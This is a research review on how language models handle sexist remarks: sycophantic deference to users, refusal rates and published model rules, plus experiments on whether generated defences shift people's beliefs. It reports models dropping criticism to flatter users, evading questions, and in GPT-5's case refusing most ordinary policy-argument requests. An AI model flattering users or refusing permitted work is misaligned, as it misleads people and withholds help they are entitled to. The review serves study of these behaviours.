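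A better way to isolate deference is to keep the text the same and change only who it is attributed to. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They asked seven models to comment on the narrator's actions in 200 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", presenting the narrator as someone other than the user. They then sent the same posts as the user's own messages. Where a model had first criticised the narrator, it dropped the criticism in 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46% (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases. The models were much less likely to start criticising a narrator they had first cleared.

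This result is harder to interpret because only the third-party version asked the model to comment. In the other version, a model may have softened its answer partly because nobody had asked it for an evaluation. These posts normally ask who was at fault, though, so the problem is less serious here than with posts that only state an opinion. A third condition, in which the user presents the post as his own and asks for an honest assessment, would show how much of the effect is deference.

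### What this means for a user with a sexist view

Another part of Li and colleagues' study offers the nearest evidence of how a chatbot would respond to a man who sent it the sacred-duty remark as his own opinion. That part used 400 posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. The posts covered opinions of all kinds, and Li and colleagues did not report results for sexist ones separately.

When a model fully disagreed with an opinion presented as someone else's, it almost never agreed with the same opinion presented as the user's. It more often conceded part of the point, as GPT-4o did in 13% of these cases and Llama 3.3 70B did in 47%. The results therefore give little reason to expect a chatbot to endorse open misogyny because the user believes in it.

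Models may respond differently to implicit sexism. They most often responded to a third party's opinion by agreeing with some of it and criticising the rest. When the opinion was the user's own, this mixed response became full agreement in 10% of cases for GPT-4o, 14% for Claude and 40% for Llama. The "it depends" answers that Aoyagui and colleagues collected are similarly mixed, and the later models gave them for roughly a quarter to a third of the subtle scenarios. Models might therefore fully agree with a remark when its author asks about it, even if they would give a bystander a qualified answer. Neither study tested this, but researchers could by giving models the EDOS-implicit posts both as the user's opinion and as a stranger's.

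A model can also avoid the question. GPT-5 took no position on 24% of the opinions that it had partly agreed with when they were presented as a third party's. In reply to the sacred-duty remark, a model might praise what mothers do for their families without addressing whether women owe it to anyone. It would not be defending the remark, since it would neither deny the sexism nor justify it. But the man may well take the answer as approval, and he would hear none of the objections based on Care and Equality.

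*The Moral Cost of Agreement* reports that when users stated strongly positive moral ratings, these had little effect on models' own ratings or even lowered them. A man who insists that his remark is admirable may therefore gain less approval from a model than one who mentions it in passing, although the study tested numerical ratings rather than conversation.

The user's mood may matter more. Li and colleagues told the models that the user had recently been lonely, angry, happy or in some other mood. Loneliness had the largest effect on judgements of the user's actions, raising the share of dropped criticisms by 13 percentage points on average. Anger and distress mostly led models to take no position on opinions they had disagreed with. For GPT-4o, anger raised the share of such evasions by 63 percentage points, though this figure is based on only about 38 posts. Claude's answers changed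 little when the system instructions described the user's mood, but it dropped more criticism of the user's actions when the user himself mentioned being distressed.

Many of the men whose comments are in EDOS posted on forums built around resentment of women. If they made the same complaints to a chatbot and said they were lonely or angry, it would probably criticize them less than it would a cheerful user with the same opinion.

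## When models refuse, and what their makers' rules say

Of the models Guo and colleagues tried, only Claude 2 declined to defend sexist posts. They attribute this to Anthropic's efforts to train it against sexist, racist and toxic text. None of the eight models in the main experiment refused, even when they had labelled a post sexist themselves. Mistral was the best of the eight at recognising sexist posts, yet it also wrote defences of them.

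Recognising sexism is therefore not enough to make a model refuse. The detection question and the request for a defence came separately, and a model that can correctly identify sexism will still write the defence unless it has been trained to decline such requests.

### Is explicit sexism easier to refuse?

Guo and colleagues left out explicit sexism partly because they expected alignment training to stop models from defending it, but they did not test this. All 50 posts in their trial were implicit, so Claude 2's behaviour shows only that implicit sexism can be enough to trigger a refusal. The other models' compliance would support this expectation if the same models had refused to defend threats and open insults, but the trial included none. The same prompts could be used to test this on the 2,714 comments in EDOS's two explicit categories.

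The best classifiers of 2023 missed implicit sexist comments only about five percentage points more often than explicit ones. If a model refused whenever it recognised sexism, and recognised it about as well as those classifiers, its refusal rate would be about five points lower for implicit comments. A much larger difference would have to come from training that targets open abuse in particular.

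No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to break down refusals by how openly sexist a statement is. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* reports high refusal rates, but its requests were for arguments about policy, such as lowering the voting age to 16 or rejecting a carbon tax, and none asked a model to defend a sexist statement. The researchers put 150 of these requests to 13 models, once for a female audience and once for a male one.

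| Model | Refused, female audience | Refused, male audience | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0% | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| Ten other models | 0–1.3% | 0–1.3% | 0–1.3% |

The models most likely refused because the requests named an audience. The instructions also told the model to act as a rhetorician who knows how to persuade different groups, so a request for an argument against a carbon tax became a request to sway women's opinions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, rules out using them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. When the researchers instead asked for persuasive personal messages to a male or female friend, boss or neighbour, no model refused. Amayuelas and colleagues named no audience, and the 11 models in their study declined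 only about 1% of requests for political texts. But their study used different models and topics, so repeating the 150 requests without an audience would be a better test.

GPT-5 declined 15 percentage points more often when the audience was female, which is too large a gap to be due to chance. The smaller gaps in the other two models are less certain. Perhaps GPT-5's training made it more cautious about targeting women than men. If so, a campaign trying to win over women gets less help from it than one trying to win over men.

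A user's stated motive can also affect whether a model refuses. In another part of the study, the researchers added a sincere or pretended reason to each personal request. For example, one user wanted to invite a friend on a hiking trip while "pretending that" the aim was to spend time together. Claude Opus 4.1 declined 35% of the requests with a pretended reason, although it had answered every personal request that gave no reason.

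The ten models that rarely refused may sometimes have declined requests because they concerned gender, whichever side the models had to argue. To compare these models on the same requests, the researchers dropped ten requests that some models had not answered properly. Of the nine they list, five concern gender or sexuality, although civil rights, the category that includes most such questions, supplied only 16 of the 150 requests. The five include arguments for and against gender-neutral bathrooms and an argument in favour of gender quotas in parliament. Refusal rates were so low, though, that this pattern depends on a handful of answers.

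A proper test of Guo and colleagues' claim would use two requests that mention no audience or motive and differ only in the statement to be defended: the sacred-duty remark in one and "I hate women" in the other. The test would also have to count evasive answers, because a model can technically comply while saying almost nothing in the statement's favour.

### Two of OpenAI's rules

Published rules are indirect evidence of how models behave, since they describe what a developer wants its models to do. OpenAI concedes in the 2025 document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. But the rules show which requests a developer had in mind, and they usually give fuller reasons for refusing or answering than a model's refusal does.

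OpenAI ranks its rules by authority. No instruction to the model can override a root rule. A user-level rule is a default that a user can change with an explicit instruction, and a guideline is a weaker default that context alone can change. When two rules of different rank conflict, the model must follow the higher one.

A root rule forbids hateful content aimed at protected groups, including those defined by gender. It covers slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes". A model may still describe hateful content objectively in a critical, analytical or educational context, as long as it does not "endorse or legitimize" it.

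Under a user-level rule, however, models should generally fulfil requests for "perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". If a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, OpenAI wants the model to write about matters such as industrialisation while noting that his regime killed millions. OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. A developer may also instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action.

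OpenAI's examples of banned hateful content are much more extreme. A user wants taunts for a gay schoolmate, a list of reasons to put Christians in camps, or an advert for a roommate that says "no white people". All three are openly hostile or discriminatory, and none involves sexism. OpenAI's rules are thus clearest about the kind of content that Guo and colleagues left out, which somewhat supports their view that models refuse it more readily.

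The ban also names slurs, so a model trained on it would probably refuse the casual slurs in EDOS-implicit more often than the stereotypes in the same set.

### The sacred-duty remark under both rules

Suppose a user asks for help defending the remark that a woman's most sacred duty is to be a homemaker and mother. The rule that applies depends on whether the remark demeans women or expresses a contested opinion about family life. The remark praises mothers and contains no slur or insult. Glick and Fiske would still call it prejudice, but OpenAI's wording leaves open whether praise can be demeaning.

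| Request | If the remark demeans women | If it is a contested opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: argue that the remark is not sexist | Refuse, since the argument would legitimise it | Write the argument |
| Justification: argue that women do have this duty | Refuse, since the argument would endorse it | Write the argument, perhaps noting the main objections |
| Perspective report: explain why some people agree | Write it, with critical context | Write it |

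If a model classifies the remark as demeaning, the ban takes precedence over the rule about the opinion spectrum. The two columns therefore show opposite answers to the same request for a denial or a justification. Which answer applies depends on whether the remark is demeaning, a judgement close to the one on which the trained EDOS labellers often disagreed.

Only the perspective report is acceptable in both columns, and even that may need more than neutral description. In a related rule on extremism, OpenAI considers a request for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites. The model may quote an antisemitic example if it explains why the language is dehumanising, but noting only that the slogan was common in the 1930s violates the rule. By that standard, a report on why men cheer a violent threat against women should include criticism, which seems reasonable. It would be excessive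 to require criticism in every account of why people see motherhood as a calling.

Requests to deny that a remark is sexist raise a separate difficulty, because a small change in wording could call for a different answer. Someone who asks "Why isn't this sexist?" assumes that it isn't, and a model might reasonably question that assumption before arguing from it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. But someone who asks for the best case that the remark is not sexist doesn't make that assumption and wants one side of a debate.

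When a model is asked to justify a sexist statement, it matters what the argument would permit. OpenAI tells models to discuss moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance, but to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong because they violate fundamental human rights. An argument that motherhood is the highest calling belongs with questions like euthanasia, since a woman can hear it and decide otherwise. An argument that employers should therefore refuse to hire mothers supports discrimination, much as the roommate advert does. OpenAI prefers that the model write that advert without the exclusion. A model could likewise argue for the value of motherhood and leave out the part about employers.

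A researcher repeating Guo and colleagues' experiment could not count on special treatment under the 2025 rules. OpenAI allows models to classify, translate or summarise sensitive text that a user supplies, reasoning that someone who already has the text gains little from a translation. A model may therefore classify a post as sexist or not. This allowance does not cover writing a new defence of the post, because that is not a transformation of the supplied text. OpenAI also states that there is no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate. A perspective report would still be acceptable as analysis.

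### Newer rules and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI has since replaced this document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announces a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. The wording of particular rules may well have changed, but if the ban on hateful content is still a root rule, it still outranks any default in favour of arguing either side.

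Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The 2025 examples of hateful content had the same fault. Almost everyone already knows that a chatbot should not argue for putting Christians in camps, and that example doesn't help a model judge flattering remarks about women that also prescribe how they should behave.

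Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) describes the company using this set of principles to give its models traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action.

This difference could matter for implicit sexism, because the meaning of such remarks depends so much on context. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has to classify the sacred-duty remark as demeaning or not to determine which rule applies. A model trained to exercise judgement could give more weight to who is asking and what the answer is for. But its refusals would be harder to predict, and a user who thought one was unfair would have no specific rule to point to.

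The results for Claude models do not suggest a fixed tendency to refuse one side. Claude 2 declined to defend sexist posts in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.1 declined 43% of the policy arguments aimed at men or women. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most even-handed models in the test of paired political requests described earlier.

Tests of even-handedness measure whether a model gives opposing requests the same quality of help. A model that criticises the sacred-duty remark but refuses to defend it treats the two requests differently. Refusing both would be equal treatment but no help, so a test has to report refusals separately. A larger problem is that whoever designs the test has to decide which disputes have two sides that deserve equal help, and would presumably leave out a pair of essays for and against slavery. A good score on tax or immigration therefore doesn't show whether a model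 ought to be even-handed about a sexist remark.

### Whether to refuse or answer

The first reason for models to refuse is the effect on people other than the user. A woman who receives a polished argument that she belongs at home had no say in the request for it. Guo and colleagues found that the models' defences were generally consistent with existing sexist beliefs, and they warn that such arguments could strengthen those beliefs, especially if used on a large scale. They argue that adding moral reasoning to a sexist view intensifies it instead of just repeating it. Some of the defences were also bluntly sexist themselves.

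Many defences were poor as well, and a refusal in place of LLaMA-2's defence of the "accessories" remark would have lost very little.

But a refusal affects a teacher preparing a lesson as much as a man who wants to annoy his colleagues. The arguments are also easy to find, and some appear in a parliamentary speech from 1873. OpenAI reasons that translation adds little harm when the user already has the material. That reasoning applies only partly here, because a model can write a new defence of any particular post within seconds.

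A model could instead answer with context. For the sacred-duty remark, it could give the best argument from Loyalty and Purity, then point out that this argument does not explain why the duty falls on mothers and not on fathers. This would give a user who agrees with the remark a reason to doubt it, which a refusal alone does not. Guo and colleagues suggest that educators and moderators could use such material to understand where sexist beliefs come from and respond to them better.

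OpenAI's Stalin example supports this approach. If a model may argue that Stalin was a good leader, it is hard to see why it should refuse to argue for traditional motherhood. One difference is that an argument for traditional motherhood implies that half its readers owe others something because of their sex, while an argument about Soviet industry does not. This gives the model good reason to include the objections, but only weak reason to refuse altogether.

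Adding context to an argument does not always help, because a user can delete the objections before posting it. OpenAI also does not accept a disclaimer as an excuse for banned content. In one of its examples, a model violates the rules by writing a recruitment pamphlet for the extremist group ISIS, even though it first says that it does not endorse the group. Context can also be uneven, as with the caveats that Amayuelas and colleagues found mostly on one side. Where a dispute is real, a model that adds objections to the defence should also add the best replies to the criticism.

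Another objection to refusal is that it treats one side of a dispute as settled. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI calls refusal to discuss a polarising topic "a form of agenda" that favours the status quo. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI makes a related argument against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

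The objection is strongest when a model refuses to argue that a post is not sexist. The trained labellers disagreed about nearly half of the EDOS-implicit posts. If a model explains only why such a post is sexist, it presents the majority's verdict as unanimous.

It is weaker when the model refuses to write a justification. The labels do not show how many of the dissenters saw unequal treatment and approved of it and how many saw none, so they are poor evidence that people seriously disagree about whether the treatment is right. Some moral questions are also settled well enough for a developer to act on, and OpenAI treats slavery as one of them. Answering can also reinforce the status quo rather than challenge it, as when a chatbot readily supplies arguments that mothers belong at home in a place where most people already think so.

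A model that refuses to write a defence can still discuss the subject. When a user asks for an ISIS pamphlet, OpenAI wants the model to decline but explain how such pamphlets persuade people, for example that they promise belonging and set "us" against "them". A model could respond the same way when asked to justify a threat against women. A moderator who asked would learn why the threat appeals to some men without receiving anything those men could post.

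For the sacred-duty remark, answering with context seems better than refusing. People hold the view sincerely, a woman remains free to reject it, and the objections are easy to state. For a threat, a critical report gives a teacher or moderator nearly everything they need, so there is little reason to write the justification as well. How openly sexist a remark is provides only a rough guide to the right response. For example, a courteous argument for refusing to hire mothers calls for more caution than a crude joke about women drivers.

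## Experiments on people: can generated defences change beliefs?

The argument for refusing depends largely on a prediction that moral defences will strengthen readers' sexist beliefs. No published experiment appears to have tested this by showing people moral defences of implicitly sexist posts and then measuring their beliefs or behaviour. But several experiments have tested similar questions, and a theory from social psychology explains how the harm could arise.

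### How a reason can release a prejudice

Crandall and Eshleman's (2003) justification-suppression model concerns how people admit their prejudices to themselves and when they are willing to express them in public (White, Crandall and Davis, 2022).

In the model, a person has a negative feeling towards a group, which he may hardly be aware of. He suppresses it because other people would disapprove or because it conflicts with his idea of himself as fair. Suppression takes effort and hides the feeling without removing it. If he then finds a reason that makes the feeling look legitimate, he can express it with less guilt and fear of punishment.

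Suppose a manager resents the women on his team but keeps quiet about it. He reads an argument that loyalty to the family comes before private ambition. At the next meeting he says that a colleague up for promotion ought to think of her children. His resentment hasn't grown, but he can now express it in a way that sounds like concern.

Crandall and Eshleman call any such reason a "justification". The term would cover an argument that unequal treatment is right, but also a denial, since a man who believes his remark isn't sexist has nothing to suppress. On this account, the one-sentence defences in Guo and colleagues' experiment could do harm even though they were denials in form.

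White and colleagues apply the model to racial prejudice. They suggest that people with negative racial attitudes appeal to democratic values because this makes expressing the prejudice seem "principled" and hard to punish. One of their tests is whether people value the principle as much when nothing racist is at stake. On this view, people start with the prejudice and then look for a value to fit it. That could also explain part of the correlation between sexism and Loyalty, if sexist men come to value loyalty partly because it helps them in arguments.

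The model fits hostile sexism better than benevolent sexism. A man who thinks women are precious and need his protection isn't usually ashamed of that belief, so he suppresses little that a defence could release. If somebody has criticised his view, a defence might still give him a reason to dismiss the criticism.

A defence could do harm without changing anyone's beliefs, by making people more willing to say what they already thought. Most experiments ask for opinions before and after an argument, and a change in the answers could come from either a change in belief or a greater willingness to express an existing one.

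### A spoken argument about feminism

*The AI's Poker Face* is the closest test of belief change. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had 616 people in the UK talk aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before and after the conversation, participants answered "has feminism not gone far enough or has it gone too far?" on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups talked with the model for about ten minutes on average. The researchers told the model to hold that feminism has gone too far in one group and that it has not gone far enough in another, and gave it no position in the third. The control group had no conversation and instead recorded a short statement of their own views. The researchers told the model to keep its assigned stance "if tenable", but never told it to persuade anyone.

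| Group | People | Average change in answers | Effect compared with control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 164 | −0.22 | – |
| Model with no assigned stance | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 (−0.66 to −0.09) |
| Model arguing "not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 (−1.29 to −0.64) |
| Model arguing "too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 (+0.14 to +0.62) |

The effects in the last column adjust for people's starting opinions. All three are statistically significant, but the "too far" effect is small. The starting opinions had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.7 points, and the effect is about a seventh of that. Roughly half of the effect comes from the control group, whose members moved towards "not far enough" after only talking about their own views.

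Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the model was more persuasive when it argued for its own default position. The figures could also mean that GPT-4o was about equally easy to steer in either direction, from a starting point that leaned towards feminism. The group whose chatbot had no assigned stance is arguably the more realistic comparison, because many people would otherwise talk to a chatbot like that. Compared with this group, the instruction to argue "too far" moved opinion by about 0.75 points and the opposite instruction by about 0.59.

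This is surprising because GPT-4o was more evasive when it argued "too far". Frantzi and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the tactics in all 452 conversations. GPT-4o hedged in 89% of the "too far" conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other two groups. It changed the subject to avoid a point in 55%, compared with 21% to 27%.

The model was least likely to address the reasons people had given for their opinion when it argued "too far" with people who disagreed. It did so in 25% of those conversations, compared with 92% of conversations with people who agreed. When it argued "not far enough", it addressed people's reasons in 83% of conversations with those who disagreed and 95% with those who agreed.

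The figures for changing the subject are the least certain. In the 19 conversations used to check Gemini's work, one researcher found three cases and Gemini found only one of those. The figures for the other tactics had better support, although the two human coders agreed less with Gemini about when GPT-4o had introduced new evidence.

GPT-4o's training may explain the evasion, but Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far". The words "if tenable" may also have contributed, since they let a model back away from a position it can't support. A user who wants to persuade people would leave those words out and might get a more forceful argument from the same model.

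### Flattery and opinion change

The model was sycophantic in 87% to 98% of the conversations, depending on the group. People who had sycophantic conversations rated the model's arguments as 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs on an 11-point scale. They also enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other participants' did.

This is weak evidence that flattery has no effect. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of it, so the estimate has a margin of error of about half a point in either direction, larger than the whole effect of arguing "too far". The researchers also did not control which conversations contained flattery. A model might flatter people more when they resist its arguments, which would hide any effect of flattery on their opinions.

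Participants could not tell how much the model had influenced them. They rated the three versions as about equally persuasive, although one moved opinion more than twice as far as the others. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that people's ratings of a political message rarely match its measured effect.

### From feminism to sexist statements

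GPT-4o has been retired, and newer models may argue differently. Participants gave their opinions straight after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how long the changes lasted. Nearly a third of the people who began the study dropped out or were excluded. These losses did not differ significantly between the groups, but the difference was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.064), and the "too far" group ended up the smallest.

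A bigger problem for the present question is that "Feminism has gone too far" is a contested opinion, which a person can hold without thinking less of women. They might, for example, be thinking of a quota or campaign group they dislike. In a 2024 survey that Frantzi and colleagues cite, 47% of Britons said that women's equality had gone far enough. It would presumably be harder to persuade people that a woman's duty is to stay at home than to make them slightly more critical of feminism.

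Frantzi and colleagues note that people who already leaned against feminism may have felt more comfortable giving an extreme answer after the language model had generated arguments for their side. They consider this unlikely to have affected their main findings, because the "too far" effect was so small. They would treat it as a measurement problem, since nobody's opinion would really have changed, but on Crandall and Eshleman's model, making people more comfortable expressing a view they already held would itself be the harm.

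The data offer little support for the idea that the argument mainly led people to express opinions they had been holding back. If it had, people who were already critical of feminism should have changed the most. The effect did not vary significantly with people's starting opinions, and if anything it was slightly smaller for the critics. But people near the top of the scale had less room to move up, and stated opinions are a poor guide to what people are suppressing.

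### Reading a defence before judging a post

Frantzi and colleagues tested arguments about a general opinion, while Wang and colleagues tested arguments about particular posts, which are closer to what Guo and colleagues' models wrote. Each of GPT-3's defences denied that a tweet was hateful, and the direct ones made hateful tweets seem somewhat less hateful to readers.

Accusations misled readers too. Without an explanation, people rated the hatefulness of tweets that most labellers had considered harmless at 3.16 out of 5 on average. An accusation raised this to 3.64 and a defence lowered it to 2.73. A one-sided explanation therefore shifted people's judgement towards the view it supported, except that direct accusations made no difference to tweets people already considered hateful.

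Wang and colleagues also converted the ratings into the kind of decision a content moderator makes. Three people rated each tweet, and the majority decided whether it was hateful. For roughly 20% of tweets, people who had read an explanation reached a different decision from those who had not. The researchers call these misclassifications and warn that generated explanations could mislead moderators.

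The figure probably overstates the danger. Different people rated the tweets each time, and three new raters would have reversed some decisions even without reading an explanation, especially since the original labellers disagreed on half of the tweets. A second group of raters who read no explanation would have shown how many decisions would have changed anyway. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence of influence.

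Some decisions changed even when people saw the accusation and the defence together. Pairs of step-by-step explanations led to fewer changes than pairs of direct ones. The step-by-step pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end. When the researchers excluded those people, even fewer decisions changed.

The result suggests that a denial can make an implicitly sexist post look more acceptable to bystanders. That could matter even if no bystander adopts the post's view. People suppress prejudice partly because they expect others to object, and readers who see less wrong with a remark are less likely to object.

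However, the experiment doesn't show what effect moral reasoning has. GPT-3 was not instructed to appeal to moral values and could simply dispute what a tweet meant. Justifying the sacred-duty remark would require persuading readers that women really have such a duty, which is much harder than making a tweet seem somewhat less hateful.

### The same stereotype from a more lifelike chatbot

Another group of experiments did use a sexist claim, but varied how a chatbot presented it. In *Stereo-typing*, Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues (2024) had 990 people use a chatbot that endorsed the false stereotype that men outperform women in mathematics. Some participants saw the words appear with a typing animation, as if somebody were writing them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported at a psychology conference in 2025 that the animation increased women's belief in the stereotype. It seemed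 to work by making the chatbot appear more human.

A 2026 version of this research, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, reports four experiments with 2,774 adults in the United States. Politically conservative women rated the mathematics stereotype as more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, but liberal women and conservative men did not. The researchers traced the effect to impressions that the chatbot had something like a mind and that it could be trusted.

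In the last experiment, the chatbot stated a different gender stereotype, one that liberals are more inclined to believe. This time the lifelike features influenced liberal women, but only indirectly. They changed how the women saw the chatbot, which was linked to greater belief in the stereotype. The researchers suggest that women are most susceptible when a stereotype already fits their politics.

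In these experiments, the chatbot made the same claim whether or not it had lifelike features, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of those features, not the effect of the claim on people's beliefs. The comparison also did not involve a moral argument. "Men are better at mathematics" is a statement about ability, and a chatbot could assert it without saying that anyone should be treated differently.

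They do point to a harm that Crandall and Eshleman's model leaves out. The people whose beliefs changed were women, the targets of the stereotype. A defence of the sacred-duty remark might likewise have its greatest effect on a woman who already half believes it, by making her feel guilty about going back to work. A study that tested only whether men became more openly sexist would miss this.

The results also suggest that the same defence could have different effects depending on where it appears. A reader may trust it more in a friendly chat than in an anonymous forum post.

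### When people write with the model's words

A user who requests a defence may post it as his own, which can affect what he believes. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) cites research showing that people who argue for a position they did not hold tend to move towards it.

In their own experiment, 672 people assessed two candidates, Jennifer and John, for a financial analyst job while a writing assistant suggested phrases as they typed. Its suggestions about John were always neutral, while those about Jennifer were neutral, stereotypically feminine (such as "supportive") or stereotypically masculine (such as "analytical"). People who received the masculine suggestions judged Jennifer more competent, chose her as leader more often and offered her a higher salary. They were also less willing to work with her, which the researchers interpret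 as a possible backlash against a woman who doesn't fit the stereotype.

This shows that a few words from a model can change how people judge a particular woman, at least for the length of an experiment. The change mostly favoured Jennifer, but there is no obvious reason why suggestions couldn't also work against a candidate. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), cited by Frantzi and colleagues, found that biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues.

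Neither result transfers directly to requested defences. Liu and colleagues' participants were writing their own assessments, and the suggestions appeared as they wrote. A man who asks for a defence of his remark knows the answer will favour his side and may copy it without thinking. He also probably agrees with the defence already, so it may change little except his confidence.

### Do the effects last?

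A brief change in a survey answer would do little harm. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change moral judgements for longer, with 53 people whose average age was about 23. They rated how immoral certain behaviour was, then discussed it with a chatbot, which argued for leniency if their rating was above the midpoint of the scale and for strictness if it was below. Forty-seven of them also took part in a follow-up, and the study concluded that the changes lasted.

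The discussions that argued for leniency resemble a justification of sexist treatment, since the chatbot was trying to make something seem less wrong. But some of the change in people's ratings would have happened without the chatbot's arguments. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time, and the chatbot always pushed them from their first answer towards the middle. The conclusion therefore depends on the comparison with a neutral chatbot, which discussed non-moral subjects with the same people. The study had so few participants that the result needs repeating.

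Chen and colleagues provide firmer evidence that changes in opinion can last. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower university fees that US states charge their own residents. Its arguments raised support for such policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, relative to a control group that watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later the effect was 0.21 points.

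Here the researchers did tell the model to persuade, and they gave it detailed advice on how to build rapport and answer objections. Their results show how persuasive a chatbot can be with such instructions, but views about women may be harder to change than views about university fees, which most people have probably thought about less.

### Misuse on a large scale

Guo and colleagues were particularly worried about large-scale use. The danger depends on how persuasive the text is and how many people read it. Chen and colleagues argue that research on AI persuasion has mostly ignored readership, because participants in an experiment are paid for their attention.

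Chen and colleagues found that AI had no advantage in persuasiveness. A three-minute video of a teacher changed opinions on immigration about as much as a conversation with Claude did. In a second experiment, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After allowing for the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, against $100 for conventional methods. However, conventional campaigns were much easier to expand, because few voters will talk politics with a chatbot.

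Those findings date from 2025, and the models have improved. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), whom Frantzi and colleagues cite, found that AI systems are now more persuasive than expert humans. The cost estimate may be out of date for the same reason.

Reaching people is also a different problem for sexist defences. People can see a reply under a post without joining a conversation, and a model can write thousands of replies cheaply. One or two sentences will probably persuade less than a ten-minute talk, but GPT-3's direct explanations were only a few dozen words long and still shifted readers' ratings. A man who asks a chatbot to defend his own remark is already looking for the argument, so reaching him is not a problem.

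Large numbers of generated replies could also do harm without persuading anyone. If people suppress sexist views because they expect disapproval, hundreds of polite, principled replies defending a sexist post may convince its supporters that most people agree with them, and they would feel freer to speak. None of the experiments described here tests this, since each participant interacted with a single model or read explanations from one.

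### What a direct test would need

Much of the method already exists. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) tested generated replies that challenge stereotypes. It showed people short online exchanges in which a negative stereotype about women received either a challenge or a neutral reply. Researchers could add a moral defence as another kind of reply.

The experiments would need several versions of the defence. If a denial, a justification and a perspective report on the same post all had the same effect, the moral argument would matter less than the presence of a sympathetic reply. Including a defence that names no moral value, such as "he was only joking", would show whether appealing to Loyalty or Authority adds to the effect. The posts should come from EDOS-implicit without the casual slurs, so that readers respond to the belief rather than an offensive word.

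The study should measure belief and expression separately. Participants could say privately whether they agree with the post, and then whether they would repeat it in front of colleagues or object if someone else did. If a defence made people more willing to repeat the post but left their private agreement unchanged, that would support Crandall and Eshleman's account. Researchers would have to measure sexist attitudes some days beforehand, because a questionnaire on sexism just before the posts would make people wary. A follow-up after a few weeks would show whether any effect lasts.

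Such a study would expose people to arguments that might make them more sexist. Frantzi and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. Afterwards, they told participants what instructions the model had received and gave them material on gender equality. In a study of moral defences, researchers could also end by showing each participant the best criticism of the post and checking whether it undoes the defence's effect.

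Finally, some participants should read defences that people wrote. Men on the forums that supplied the EDOS comments already defend such remarks to one another, so a model's defence adds to the danger only if it is more effective than theirs or reaches people who would not otherwise see one.

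## Evidence on the uses of eliciting such defences

Guo and colleagues suggest that generated defences could help educators, moderators and people who write counterspeech (replies meant to challenge a hostile or stereotyping post). They tested none of these uses, so most of the evidence comes from other research.

### Understanding why people accept sexist remarks

The only direct evidence for this use is the raters' helpfulness scores. The raters said the generated defences helped because they had found it hard to think of defences themselves. The benefit is limited, since none of them could tell whether a defence gave anyone's actual reason.

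Guo and colleagues go further and suggest that language models might act as "mirrors of differing social norms in the real world". They accept that a model can misapply moral reasoning to a particular post, but think the arguments as a whole reveal patterns in society.

The models' arguments probably resemble ones people make, since the models learnt from what people wrote. But to reveal a pattern in society, the arguments would also have to appear in roughly the same proportions as they do among people. Suppose 60% of the people who accept a remark cite loyalty to the family and 40% say it is a joke. A model that always gives the most probable answer, as most of the eight models nearly did, would cite loyalty every time. Combining several models, which Guo and colleagues suggest gives a fuller picture, would not correct this error, because all eight had to choose from the same six values.

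The study by Aoyagui and colleagues comes closest to a test against real people. When their respondents defended a remark, they most often cited the speaker's intentions, which are missing from the list of six values. GPT-3, which had no chat training, gave the answers most like the human ones, so chat training may make a model's answers more careful but less typical of the public.

A proper test would start by asking people who accept a particular remark why they do, in their own words, before they see any list of values. Researchers would need about 400 supporters of the remark to estimate the share who give a certain reason to within five percentage points. Coders could then sort the human and generated reasons into the same categories without knowing which came from a model. Researchers could also show supporters a mixture of the two and ask which reasons they share.

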